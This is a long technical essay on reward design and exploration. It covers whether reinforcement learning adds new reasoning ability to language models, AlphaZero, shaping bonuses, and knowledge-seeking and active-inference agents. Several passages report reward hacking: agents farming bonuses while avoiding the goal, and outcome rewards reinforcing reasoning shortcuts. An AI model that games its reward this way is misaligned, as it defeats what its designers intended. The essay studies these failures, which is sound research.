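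The songbird result is the most direct evidence about rewards, because it shows a brain computing a training signal from something the animal has learned. The cell types are weaker evidence, since the same regions also control breathing, body temperature and reflexes. None of this confirms that Thought Assessors exist. Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details, and Marblestone called it "very speculative" in his interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*.

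### A reward designed by hand

A designer could also skip the search and write the drives directly. LeCun (2022), then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an agent that tries to keep a single number low, its level of discomfort:

discomfort = intrinsic cost now + predicted intrinsic cost later

The intrinsic cost is hardwired, and training never changes it. His suggestions include making it low when a legged robot stands up, when the agent has plenty of energy, when it influences its surroundings, when it meets a new situation, or when people nearby are happy, and making it high near a fire. A second module, the critic, retrieves past situations from memory along with the intrinsic costs that followed, and learns to predict the costs from the situations. To act, the agent uses a world model to predict the results of a series of actions, adjusts the series to lower the total discomfort, takes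 the first action, and then plans again.

In Byrnes's terms, the intrinsic cost corresponds to the steering subsystem, and the critic resembles the one Thought Assessor that predicts how rewarding a thought is. The proposal has no equivalent of the other Thought Assessors, which leaves a problem unsolved. The intrinsic cost is a fixed formula, but its input comes from a perception module that changes during training. Byrnes has pointed out that it is unclear how the formula could keep working as the representation changes. A formula for other people's happiness would also need some way to recognise happiness.

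LeCun names the drives without giving formulas or relative weights, and he reports no experiments. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists exactly how to train the critic among the details still to be defined. The intrinsic cost isn't entirely fixed, because another module, the configurator, may adjust it to suit the situation. How to train the configurator was also undecided.

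### Does competence require rich rewards?

Marblestone suspects that specific innate rewards help explain how people learn so much from so little data. He told Patel that machine learning favours simple objectives, such as predicting the next token, whereas evolution may have given different brain areas different objectives and switched them on at different stages of development, creating a built-in curriculum. The human genome, with about 3 billion letters, is too small to store much detailed knowledge of the world, but a reward might take only one line of computer code, so a thousand of them would take up very little space.

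Byrnes shares this picture of the brain but not the conclusion about competence. He doesn't attribute human abilities to human rewards, and he thinks a fairly simple reward could produce a system far more capable than people. In his view, the rich part of the reward mainly shapes what a person comes to value, including kindness and social norms, and a capable system without it might not care about people at all. He points out that if we reversed AlphaZero's reward, the same program would become very good at losing. A simple reward could still include more than one drive, and Byrnes considers it plausible that such a system would need curiosity to work at all.

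How fast people learn doesn't settle where a general-purpose reward could come from. Meta AI compares a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with self-driving systems that need millions of labelled examples or more. But the teenager has spent many years learning to see and move, and engineers have designed roads and cars around human abilities. Marblestone could reply that innate rewards guided that early learning by drawing a baby's attention to faces and voices.

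The optimal reward framework makes this disagreement more precise. In its experiments, extra rewards made up for the learner's limits. If Byrnes is right, the advantage of a rich reward over a simple one should mostly disappear as learners improve, whereas if Marblestone is right, it should remain large, at least when data are scarce. Both could be right about different systems, because a child has one life to learn in, while a developer can sometimes give a program thousands of years of simulated experience. The experiments used small grid worlds, so they don't show how large the advantage would be for a powerful learner.

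### One lifetime per measurement

Finding out would take a lot of computation, because an outer search gets only one fitness score from each lifetime. In the boxes experiment, 54,000 reward functions, each tested in 200 environments, make 10.8 million lifetimes. At 10,000 steps per lifetime, that is 108 billion steps, or 216 billion for the version with longer lifetimes. The real totals were higher, because Singh and colleagues tested each reward function with several settings of the learning method.

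A computer that simulates a million steps per second would complete 108 billion steps in 30 hours. But if each lifetime were a day's training for a larger agent, 10.8 million lifetimes would take one machine nearly 30,000 years. Richer rewards also have more possible settings. If each of the six adjustable coefficients in Bailey's simulation could take ten values, there would be a million combinations, and each additional coefficient would multiply that number by ten.

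A good search wouldn't try every combination, and it could run many lifetimes at once. Shortening the lifetimes is harder, because the benefits of play may take a long time to appear. In the harsher boxes experiment, every reward function has zero fitness at the halfway point, so stopping there would give no information about which was best. Bailey's method avoids restarting by adjusting rewards while the population lives, but a bad adjustment can end in extinction. The agent could instead work out its objective from its own experience within a single life, which would take less computation. Samuel Gershman proposes this with what he calls subjective functions.

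## Do externally set rewards produce new competence or refined imitation?

Most developers of language models train a model to predict text that people wrote, then reward it for correct answers to questions that people chose, rather than looking for a general-purpose reward. Critics argue that neither stage can produce anything new, because text prediction yields a copy of what people do and reinforcement learning then makes the copy succeed more often. The best-known experimental case for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). If their conclusion is right, this kind of reinforcement learning can make a model much more reliable without enabling it to do anything its base model couldn't.

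### How a reward changes a base model

Many recipes subtract a penalty when the trained model departs from the base model. For a given question, let p₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, p(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and r(y) the reward. The objective is then:

average reward − β × D(p, p₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the trained model favours answers that the base model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is:

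p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no policy does better, we can rearrange the formula to give r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective. The p₀ terms cancel, which leaves:

β log Z − β × D(p, p\*)

The first term doesn't depend on p, and D is never negative, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*.

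If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 148 when β is 0.2. At that value, a success rate of 1% rises to 60%, but a rate of one in a million rises to only about 0.015%, and a rate of zero stays at zero.

In practice, training often fails before this limit matters, because it can only reward answers the model has produced. A common method samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing about that question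 from the reward, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

Hard questions mostly produce groups with no correct answer. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one about 0.016% of the time, so the model would need about 6,250 groups, on average, to get one it could learn from.

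### Why selection can still add up

These calculations are weaker evidence than they look. Some recipes drop the penalty, and others make it tiny. Yue and colleagues tried a β of 0.001, which in the formula would let the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula also assumes that the base model stays fixed, but a developer can treat the trained model as the new base and train again. With β at 0.2, three rounds multiply the odds by about 3.3 million, enough to raise a success rate from one in a million to 77%, provided the model samples some correct answers along the way.

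Skills can also combine. Suppose a hard problem has three steps and the base model gets each one right 1% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem 0.0001% of the time, and rewarding whole solutions would raise that to 0.015%. But if the training set also included easier problems that train each step separately, the success rate on each step would rise to 60%. The model would then solve the whole problem about 22% of the time, without ever having been rewarded for solving it.

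This example assumes that a model with all three skills can already chain them together. *Select and Improve* (2026) tests that assumption on modular arithmetic problems, where each step of a chain needs the previous step's result. Two models had supervised training on the individual skills, and one of them also trained on two-step chains. Both then went through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five steps. The model that had seen two-step chains got better at the longer ones, and the other didn't improve at all. The paper acknowledges a tension with a 2025 result by Yuan and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

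*Composition-RL* (2026) is more encouraging. It joins existing problems into pairs, where the model needs the answer to the first problem to solve the second. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems. This is consistent with *Select and Improve*, because an ordinary language model has probably read many multi-step solutions and so doesn't have to learn chaining from scratch.

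### Counting the problems a model can solve

Researchers often give a model many attempts at each problem to tell whether training produced a new ability or made an old one more reliable. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 test problems on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves 60 of them on 90% of its attempts and never solves the other 40.

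| Model | One attempt per problem | 100 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 99.4% |
| Trained | 54% | 60% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model solves more problems when each gets about 18 or more.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On six sets of mathematics problems, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with reinforcement learning. They ran similar tests on programming and on problems with diagrams, usually starting from models that had already had some supervised training. The reinforcement-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version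 at 128 attempts.

They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Results on individual problems are similar. On the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a trained model solved 19, all among the 23 that its base model could solve. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, only one of which its base model could not solve.

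With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that looked guessable and read the solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had solved seven. They set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. Programming is a better check because a guessed program will almost never pass a full set of unit tests, and the curves crossed there too.

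A more likely cause of this narrowing than the penalty is that all the problems share one network, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. The penalty formula doesn't explain the narrowing, because under it the success rate rises on every problem the base model can sometimes solve, so pass@k should go up at every k. The penalty itself doesn't seem to be the cause either, because Yue and colleagues left it out of their controlled runs, and adding it back made pass@128 much worse. The trained model's answers also become less varied. Raising the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's helped slightly but didn't close the gap.

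Distillation had the opposite effect. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model beat its base model at every k. In these experiments, then, imitating a stronger model added competence that training on reward didn't.

### Longer training and harder practice

One reply is that these models didn't train for long enough. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) claim in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall as training went on, but they leave open whether a model trained on a larger scale would eventually overtake the base model.

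The answer also seems to depend on the task and the size of the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compares models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. On AIME, the smaller trained model showed the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, falling behind its base model as the number of attempts grew, but the larger one stayed ahead throughout. On Zebra Puzzle, a logic task that base models have probably seen less often, trained models of both sizes solved problems that their base models could not. The paper also warns that pass@k is sensitive to sampling settings.

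Cai and colleagues tried to fix the problem of groups in which every answer is wrong. Their method has three stages, which they ran three times in succession:

1. Sample each training problem 256 times to find the ones that the model rarely or never solves.
2. Ask a stronger model to write solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and train the model to imitate them.
3. Run ordinary reinforcement learning on problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt fails.

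Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, the new method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with changes ranging from +24.4 to −18.2. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The new method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

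A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If the attempts are independent, even a model with a 1.2% success rate would fail all 256 about 5% of the time. A more serious difficulty is that the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues compare their method with the starting models and with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not with the teacher's solutions alone, so we can't tell how much the reward contributed. Their result still suggests that a few dozen good examples can make a reward much more useful.

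### Which decisions does the training change?

Pass@k measures only whether at least one of a model's k answers is correct. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also examines the content of the answers. Reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems.

They first tested whether sharpening alone explained the gain from reinforcement learning, by shifting the base model further towards the answers it was already most likely to give. On an easier set of problems, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain, depending on the model. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement. This counts against the crudest version of the criticism, that training only makes the base model more confident. It does not count against the penalty formula, because the formula favours correct answers, and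 the base model's most likely answer is often wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then built a hybrid of the two models. At each step, it compares each model's most likely token. If the tokens match, the base model generates the next token as usual. If they differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet pass@1 rose to 18.4%, which recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

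Part of the gain came from beginning with "Alright", as the trained model usually did. Making the base model begin that way raised its pass@1 to 13.2%. The later choices mattered more but were hard to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's score to 4.5%. In the successful answers that Zhang and colleagues examined, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training may have improved the model's ability to sense when its reasoning had gone wrong.

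A larger run, with at least 256 answers per problem from each system, compared coverage:

| System | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The base model caught up with the trained model by 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid beat the trained model, so the gain in accuracy doesn't have to come with a loss of variety. The hybrid's lead over the base model is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues add that these results don't prove that training created lines of reasoning the base model could never have produced.

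The hybrid result weakens one of Yue and colleagues' arguments. They showed that the base model assigns high probability, on average, to the tokens in the trained model's answers, and concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model. They measured this on only two problems. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide a few that the base model would rarely choose, and those few may be what makes the answer correct.

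A better score also doesn't guarantee better reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and cut its written reasoning short at different points to see whether the answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the answer depended less on the reasoning after training than before. On puzzles where the reasoning mattered little after training, a model trained to answer straight away did about as well. Because the reward depended only on the answer, training could reinforce shortcuts. A little supervised training beforehand, or an additional reward for reasoning that affects the answer, largely fixed this.

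### AlphaZero had no one to imitate

AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi without imitating human players. It started from random play and improved by playing against itself, with the rules but no human games. The cleanest comparison with imitation comes from its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) also trained a similar network to imitate expert games. That network was better at predicting human experts' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

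AlphaZero's reward was also external, since the rules of the game determine who wins. An externally set reward can therefore produce new competence, but it seems to do so less readily in language models, and that difference needs explaining.

Self-play keeps the reward informative. Against an opponent of equal strength, the program wins about half its games, and Cai and colleagues show that a success rate of one half gives a group of attempts the best chance of containing both successes and failures. With 16 attempts, that chance is over 99.99%, compared with 0.016% for the hard question described earlier. The opponent improves along with the program, which keeps the success rate near one half, whereas a fixed list of mathematics problems does not get harder as the program improves.

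AlphaZero also searches through many possible continuations before each move, and training then shifts the network towards the moves that the search selected. The search usually plays better than the network alone, so at every stage the network has better play than its own to imitate. AlphaZero can search this way because the rules let it work out exactly what each move leads to.

Yue and colleagues emphasise another difference, the number of options. A Go player never has more than 362 choices per move, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, thousands of times per answer. A model that started by producing random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible answers likely, but it also tends to keep the model close to those answers, because most strange answers it might try are nonsense and earn nothing.

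The comparison with AlphaZero also shows that whether an ability counts as "new" depends on how many attempts the base model gets. Nobody would call AlphaZero's play refined imitation, yet a player choosing moves at random could play any legal game of Go, including AlphaZero's best. By the standard of what is possible in principle, AlphaZero only made some of those games more frequent. Yue and colleagues accept that enough random sampling would eventually produce any correct solution, and they base their argument on practical budgets of a few hundred or a thousand attempts. At those budgets, it seems fair to call an ability new if the base model would almost never show it.

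### Frontier results

The controlled experiments on language models used fairly small models. Much stronger models now do things that are harder to explain as imitation, but outsiders know much less about how developers trained them.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments in which the player isn't told the goal and has to work it out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard testing setup it uses for like-for-like comparisons. A model that could only repeat familiar solutions should struggle on such a test. But developers can build practice environments that resemble a published benchmark, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about Astra's training to rule this out. It's also impossible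 to tell from the score whether the ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or both.

Open mathematical problems test novelty more directly, because there is no solution to copy. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, reported that a run with a fixed budget had solved two of the 68 open problems in its set, which is drawn from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Even one genuine solution shows that a model can go beyond the answers in its training text, though it could have done so by combining known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians often do. A run with many attempts and a reliable checker also resembles pass@k with a large k, so a success may be due more to the number of attempts than to training on the reward.

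These results make it hard to argue that systems trained on human text can only reproduce what people have already done. They are much weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning in particular contributed. To isolate its contribution, a developer would have to run the base model on the same problems with the same number of attempts.

### Can human judgement limit what a system discovers?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, object to external rewards based on human prejudgement, where a person scores an action by how good it looks, without seeing what it leads to. If the action is better than the person realises, it gets a low score, and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore can't discover strategies that its judges don't appreciate.

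AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, and it made surprising moves that won. If it had instead been rewarded according to a professional's opinion of each move, training might well have removed those moves.

Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from measured consequences, such as a patient's heart rate, a student's exam results or a factory's costs. People can still provide these rewards, for example by rating a cake after eating it instead of prejudging it from the recipe. More broadly, Silver and Sutton propose that AI systems should move from learning only from human data to learning from their own interactions with the world. Sutton also presented this proposal in a talk published as Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025).

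The argument is right about the direction of the error but probably puts the limit too low. People can often recognise good work they couldn't have produced; for example, a mathematician may follow a proof she would never have found. Judges can also change their minds after seeing an unusual strategy succeed. So human judgement limits a system to what people can come to recognise, which may be well beyond what they can do themselves. Rewards based on measured consequences are vulnerable to reward hacking.

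Verifiable rewards avoid part of the difficulty. A program can pass a unit test even if it looks strange, and a proof checker will accept a proof that no mathematician would have thought of. But comparing an output with a reference answer works only if somebody already knows the answer, and people usually choose the questions for all three kinds of check. Some researchers therefore have the model write its own tasks.

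### Replacing text prediction with reward

If pretraining on human text both guides exploration and confines it, one could try doing without it. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-Based Pretraining*. Gershman, a co-author, also proposed subjective functions.

They gave language models algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that the models' reasoning transferred poorly to these unfamiliar settings. Their explanation is that text prediction teaches reasoning and knowledge together, so a model learns how to reason about the things it has read about rather than how to reason in general. They would separate the two with three changes:

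- **Reward from the start:** the model learns to reason by reinforcement learning from scratch, in place of next-token prediction.
- **Synthetic tasks:** it practises on a graded series of artificial problems and later transfers what it has learned to ordinary language.
- **A short context:** it sees only a small amount of text at once, which gives it fewer chances to exploit accidental patterns among the tokens.

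Knowledge would sit in a large external memory, and the model would learn to look things up.

Poor transfer in the tested models is a reason to look for alternatives, but it doesn't show that learning from reward alone would work. AlphaZero, the obvious precedent, had exact rules and an opponent that was always at the right level, and a language model without pretraining would have neither. The artificial tasks would have to be easy enough for an almost random model to solve some of them, and varied enough for the skills to carry over to problems in ordinary language.

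## How should an agent explore when it does not know what world it is in?

An agent with no human text to imitate has to learn about its world by acting in it, and exploring usually means giving up some reward in the meantime. Decision theory specifies exactly how much exploring is worthwhile if the agent has a reward and unlimited time to compute. Most practical proposals are designed to work without one or the other.

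### Planning to learn

The exact answer treats the agent's knowledge as part of its situation. In an ordinary decision problem, a robot's state might be its position. In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, an idea from the 1950s, the state also includes everything the robot has done and observed. The robot starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each world it might be in, and updates these probabilities after every observation. If it looks behind a door and returns to its starting position, it is in a new state because it now knows what is behind the door. The best policy earns the most reward on average across the possible worlds, counting the reward it earns while learning.

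*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) illustrates this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed earns a reward of 21 per step. The caterpillar can also crawl to a nearby bush, but it loses 5 by doing so. In 10% of possible worlds, eating at the bush earns 150 per step, and in the rest it earns nothing. The caterpillar finds out which kind of world it is in by taking a bite of the bush, and it loses another 5 if it crawls back.

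Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95. Eating the weed forever is worth 21/(1 − 0.95) = 420. If the caterpillar goes to the bush, its return from the first bite onwards depends on what it finds:

- **Food (10%):** it stays and earns 150/(1 − 0.95) = 3,000.
- **No food (90%):** it gets nothing for the bite, pays 5 to crawl back and then eats the weed forever, which is worth 0 − 0.95 × 5 + 0.95² × 420 = 374.

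The average is 637. Since the first bite comes one step after the crawl, looking is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 = 600, so the caterpillar should look. If the discount factor were small enough, it should not look.

| γ | Eat the weed forever | Look at the bush |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 105 | 100.5 |
| 0.9 | 210 | 264 |
| 0.95 | 420 | 600 |

The two options are equally good when γ is about 0.815, a horizon of between five and six steps. For lower γ, the best policy never looks, even though one caterpillar in ten is next to a feast. Optimal exploration maximises reward, so it sometimes leaves the agent ignorant of which world it is in.

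The calculation favors exploring only because the caterpillar takes into account that it can change its plan later. Lidayan and colleagues compare it with an agent that has the same beliefs but chooses the best fixed plan, ignoring that it could revise the plan later. For this agent, going to the bush and staying there is worth only 280, because the bush averages 15 per step. The weed gives 21 per step, so the agent never tries the bush, whatever the discount factor. Lidayan and colleagues argue that common learning algorithms make the same mistake, which is why designers add bonuses for exploring.

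### What information is worth

Lidayan and colleagues split the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what its current position would be worth if it knew only its prior. The value of information is the difference that its experience makes:

value of information = value here with what the agent knows − value here with only the prior

On the weed, with γ at 0.95, the value of opportunity is 600. If the caterpillar learned that the bush had food, its situation would be worth −5 + 0.95 × 3,000 = 2,845, so the information would be worth 2,245. If it learned that the bush was empty, its situation would be worth 420, and the information would be worth −180. This value is negative because the news is worse than the caterpillar expected, even though it saves a wasted trip. Averaged over both answers, a reliable tip is worth about 62, so the caterpillar should give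 up at most that much reward to get one.

We can use this split to classify the rewards that designers add to a task. On this account, each added reward corrects a value that the learning algorithm would otherwise estimate incorrectly.

| What the added reward signals | Examples |
|---|---|
| There is more to learn | Prediction error, low visit counts, information gain, varied actions |
| This place is better than it seems | Being near the goal, reaching a subgoal, keeping the ball |
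| This place is worse than it seems | Penalties for surprise or for bending a robot's joints too far |
| There is more to learn and this place is better than it seems | Bonuses for optimism, unlocking new subtasks |
| There is more to learn, but some places are worse than they seem | Empowerment |

An added reward fails when it stops matching the real value of what the agent does. A penalty for surprise makes sense near an icy cliff, but in a safe building it can leave the agent staring at a wall. A bonus for prediction error can keep the agent watching a screen of random images, because they are always hard to predict, even though they never teach it anything useful.

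### Bonuses that don't change the goal

In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues found a general formula for shaping rewards, the bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives:

added reward = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Suppose the potential is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the corridor, and ignore discounting. Entering the kitchen earns 10 and leaving it costs 10, so the agent can't profit by going in and out. With discounting, almost everything cancels over an endless life, as long as the potentials stay within limits:

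(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀

The bonuses' total depends only on where the agent started, so they add the same amount to every policy's return, though they can still guide learning.

A potential based on position can't reward the agent for knowing more. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let the potential depend on the agent's whole history. For example, the potential φ could be the number of different places the agent has visited. They prove that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best learning algorithm if and only if it has this form. The theorem applies to meta-learning, in which an outer process compares learning algorithms over their whole lifetimes.

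Lidayan and colleagues tested it on a game with two slot-machine arms and ten pulls. One arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Without a bonus, the agents at first switched arms too much, and the outer process only gradually corrected this. The researchers then used as the potential the number of times the agent had pulled whichever arm paid out first. The agents learned to commit sooner and still ended up with the best strategy. When the same number was a direct reward, they ended up committing too strongly, because they kept pulling the bad arm after a lucky payout.

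Ordinary reinforcement learning needs an extra condition because the agent typically chooses a policy for one episode at a time, while its history carries over from earlier episodes. A policy could therefore look good only because it ends the episode with a high potential. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, because the potential then has almost no room left to rise.

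When only one of 100 levers pays, a bonus based on the number of different levers tried meets this condition. It led the agent to try more levers, and the agent still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied recent pulls doesn't, and it made the agent keep leaving the winning lever to earn more of the bonus.

In Mountain Car, a standard test, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The designer might reward the car for its distance from the bottom.

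| How the bonus used distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct reward for current distance | The car explored further at first, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus |
| Potential based on current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but the car learned no faster |
| Potential based on a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the goal sooner |

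The theorem guarantees that a bonus won't change the best policy, but the bonus may not help, as the second row shows. These are also small problems, and finding a good potential for Mountain Car required knowing that the car has to go backwards first.

The guarantee is of no use to an agent with no task. If the robot in the four-room building receives only potential-based bonuses, they add up to −φ₀ over its lifetime whichever room it chooses, so it has no reason to prefer one room over another.

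### Information without a reward

The value of information runs into the same difficulty. It measures how much extra reward the agent can earn because of what it knows, so without a reward every fact is worth zero. Information gain avoids this by measuring only the change in the agent's beliefs:

information gain = average of D(beliefs after observing, beliefs before)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the robot already knows that every image on the screen is equally likely, the button room is the only one of the four rooms with any information gain.

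However, information gain doesn't distinguish important facts from trivial ones. The caterpillar would gain about 0.47 bits by finding out whether the bush has food, since it is already fairly sure there is none. Suppose a coin lies under a nearby leaf, and heads and tails are equally likely. Looking at the coin would give a full bit, so an agent that maximises information gain would do that instead. A designer could give more weight to facts about food, but that would bring back a reward.

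### Agents that seek only knowledge

Some researchers have accepted this drawback and made knowledge the whole objective. Laurent Orseau introduced an entropy-seeking agent in 2011, and in 2013 he, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter introduced an information-seeking one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines both. Let ν be a possible world, and let ν(e) be the probability that it produces the observations e, given the agent's actions. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so its own prediction, ξ(e), is an average over all of them, weighted by its prior. The two agents then maximise:

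entropy-seeking value = average of −log ξ(e)

information-seeking value = average of [log ν(e) − log ξ(e)]

The first is large when observations surprise the agent. The second subtracts the surprise that would remain even if the agent knew the true world. By Bayes' rule, the second equals information gain, the average increase in the logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the true world.

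When the robot presses an untried button, it gives each picture a probability of 1/8, while someone who knew the rule would be certain. Both objectives therefore award 3 bits. On the screen, each image has a probability of 1/1,024 even for someone who knows how the screen works. The entropy-seeking agent gets 10 bits at every step, so it would stay there forever. The information-seeking agent gets 10 − 10 = 0. In a world without randomness, the two agents are the same.

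*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) confirmed this in a simulated 10 × 10 maze. When the maze contained a source of noise, the entropy-seeking agents stayed with it and stopped exploring, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In one run without the noise, the information-seeking agent had visited every reachable square well before step 200 but was still collecting evidence, because the maze contained a dispenser that worked only 75% of the time.

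An agent that values only knowledge doesn't have to choose between exploring and earning reward. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that, in the class of all deterministic computable worlds, both kinds of knowledge-seeking agent eventually do as well at their own objective as an agent that knew from the start which world it was in. AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward-maximising agent, has no such guarantee because it may stop exploring too early.

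Given these results, information gain is a good objective for learning about a small world, where the agent can learn everything, including whatever a later task requires. In a large world, the agent could use all its time gaining information that no later task requires, for example by looking at coins.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory of brains and behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, puts information and preferences into one objective. An agent chooses the plan u with the lowest expected free energy, G(u). In the form given by Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, it is:

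G(u) = −(average information gain about the hidden state x) − (average of log p̃(o))

Here o is what the agent will observe, and p̃(o) is a probability that represents how strongly the agent prefers each observation. Information gain here is the average of D(q(x|o,u), q(x|u)), where q is the agent's beliefs. If the agent prefers all observations equally, the second term is constant and the agent seeks only information.

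The preferences also determine how much the agent values information relative to the outcomes it prefers. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.9 to a meal and 0.1 to no meal. The difference in log p̃ is 2.2, so the agent would skip a guaranteed meal for anything more than 2.2 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At 0.999 and 0.001, it would need more than 6.9 nats. In the Bayes-adaptive calculation, nobody has to set this trade-off, because information is worth whatever extra reward it brings.

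Expected free energy can also be written as the sum of risk and ambiguity. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe risk as the divergence between where the agent expects to end up and where it prefers to be, and ambiguity as the uncertainty that remains about an observation even when the agent knows the state. They subtract a third term, novelty, for what the agent expects to learn about the rules of its world. One of their three test environments was a maze with a reward in one of two arms and a cue elsewhere that shows which arm. Across the three environments, they found that these terms were enough to make an agent seek information.

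In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) add information about the structure of the world to what the agent seeks. In the button room, the robot might be unsure which picture a button brings up, which is a question about a rule, or whether the order of presses matters, which is a question about structure. They test the idea on a puzzle in which the agent must look at three balls one at a time and work out the rule behind the correct answers. They acknowledge that this is only part of the problem of discovery, since the agent already has a model of the game except for what counts as correct.

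They also claim that "one cannot learn to be curious", because what is worth finding out depends on the agent's beliefs, which keep changing. This seems true of a policy that depends only on the current observation. But a policy with memory can depend on everything observed so far, and in the slot-machine experiment, agents with memory learned from reward alone when to try the other arm.

### The dark-room problem

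The broader theory behind active inference, the free energy principle, holds that living things act to keep their surprise low. An obvious objection is that they could do this best by sitting in a dark room forever. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently repeated this objection, according to a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*.

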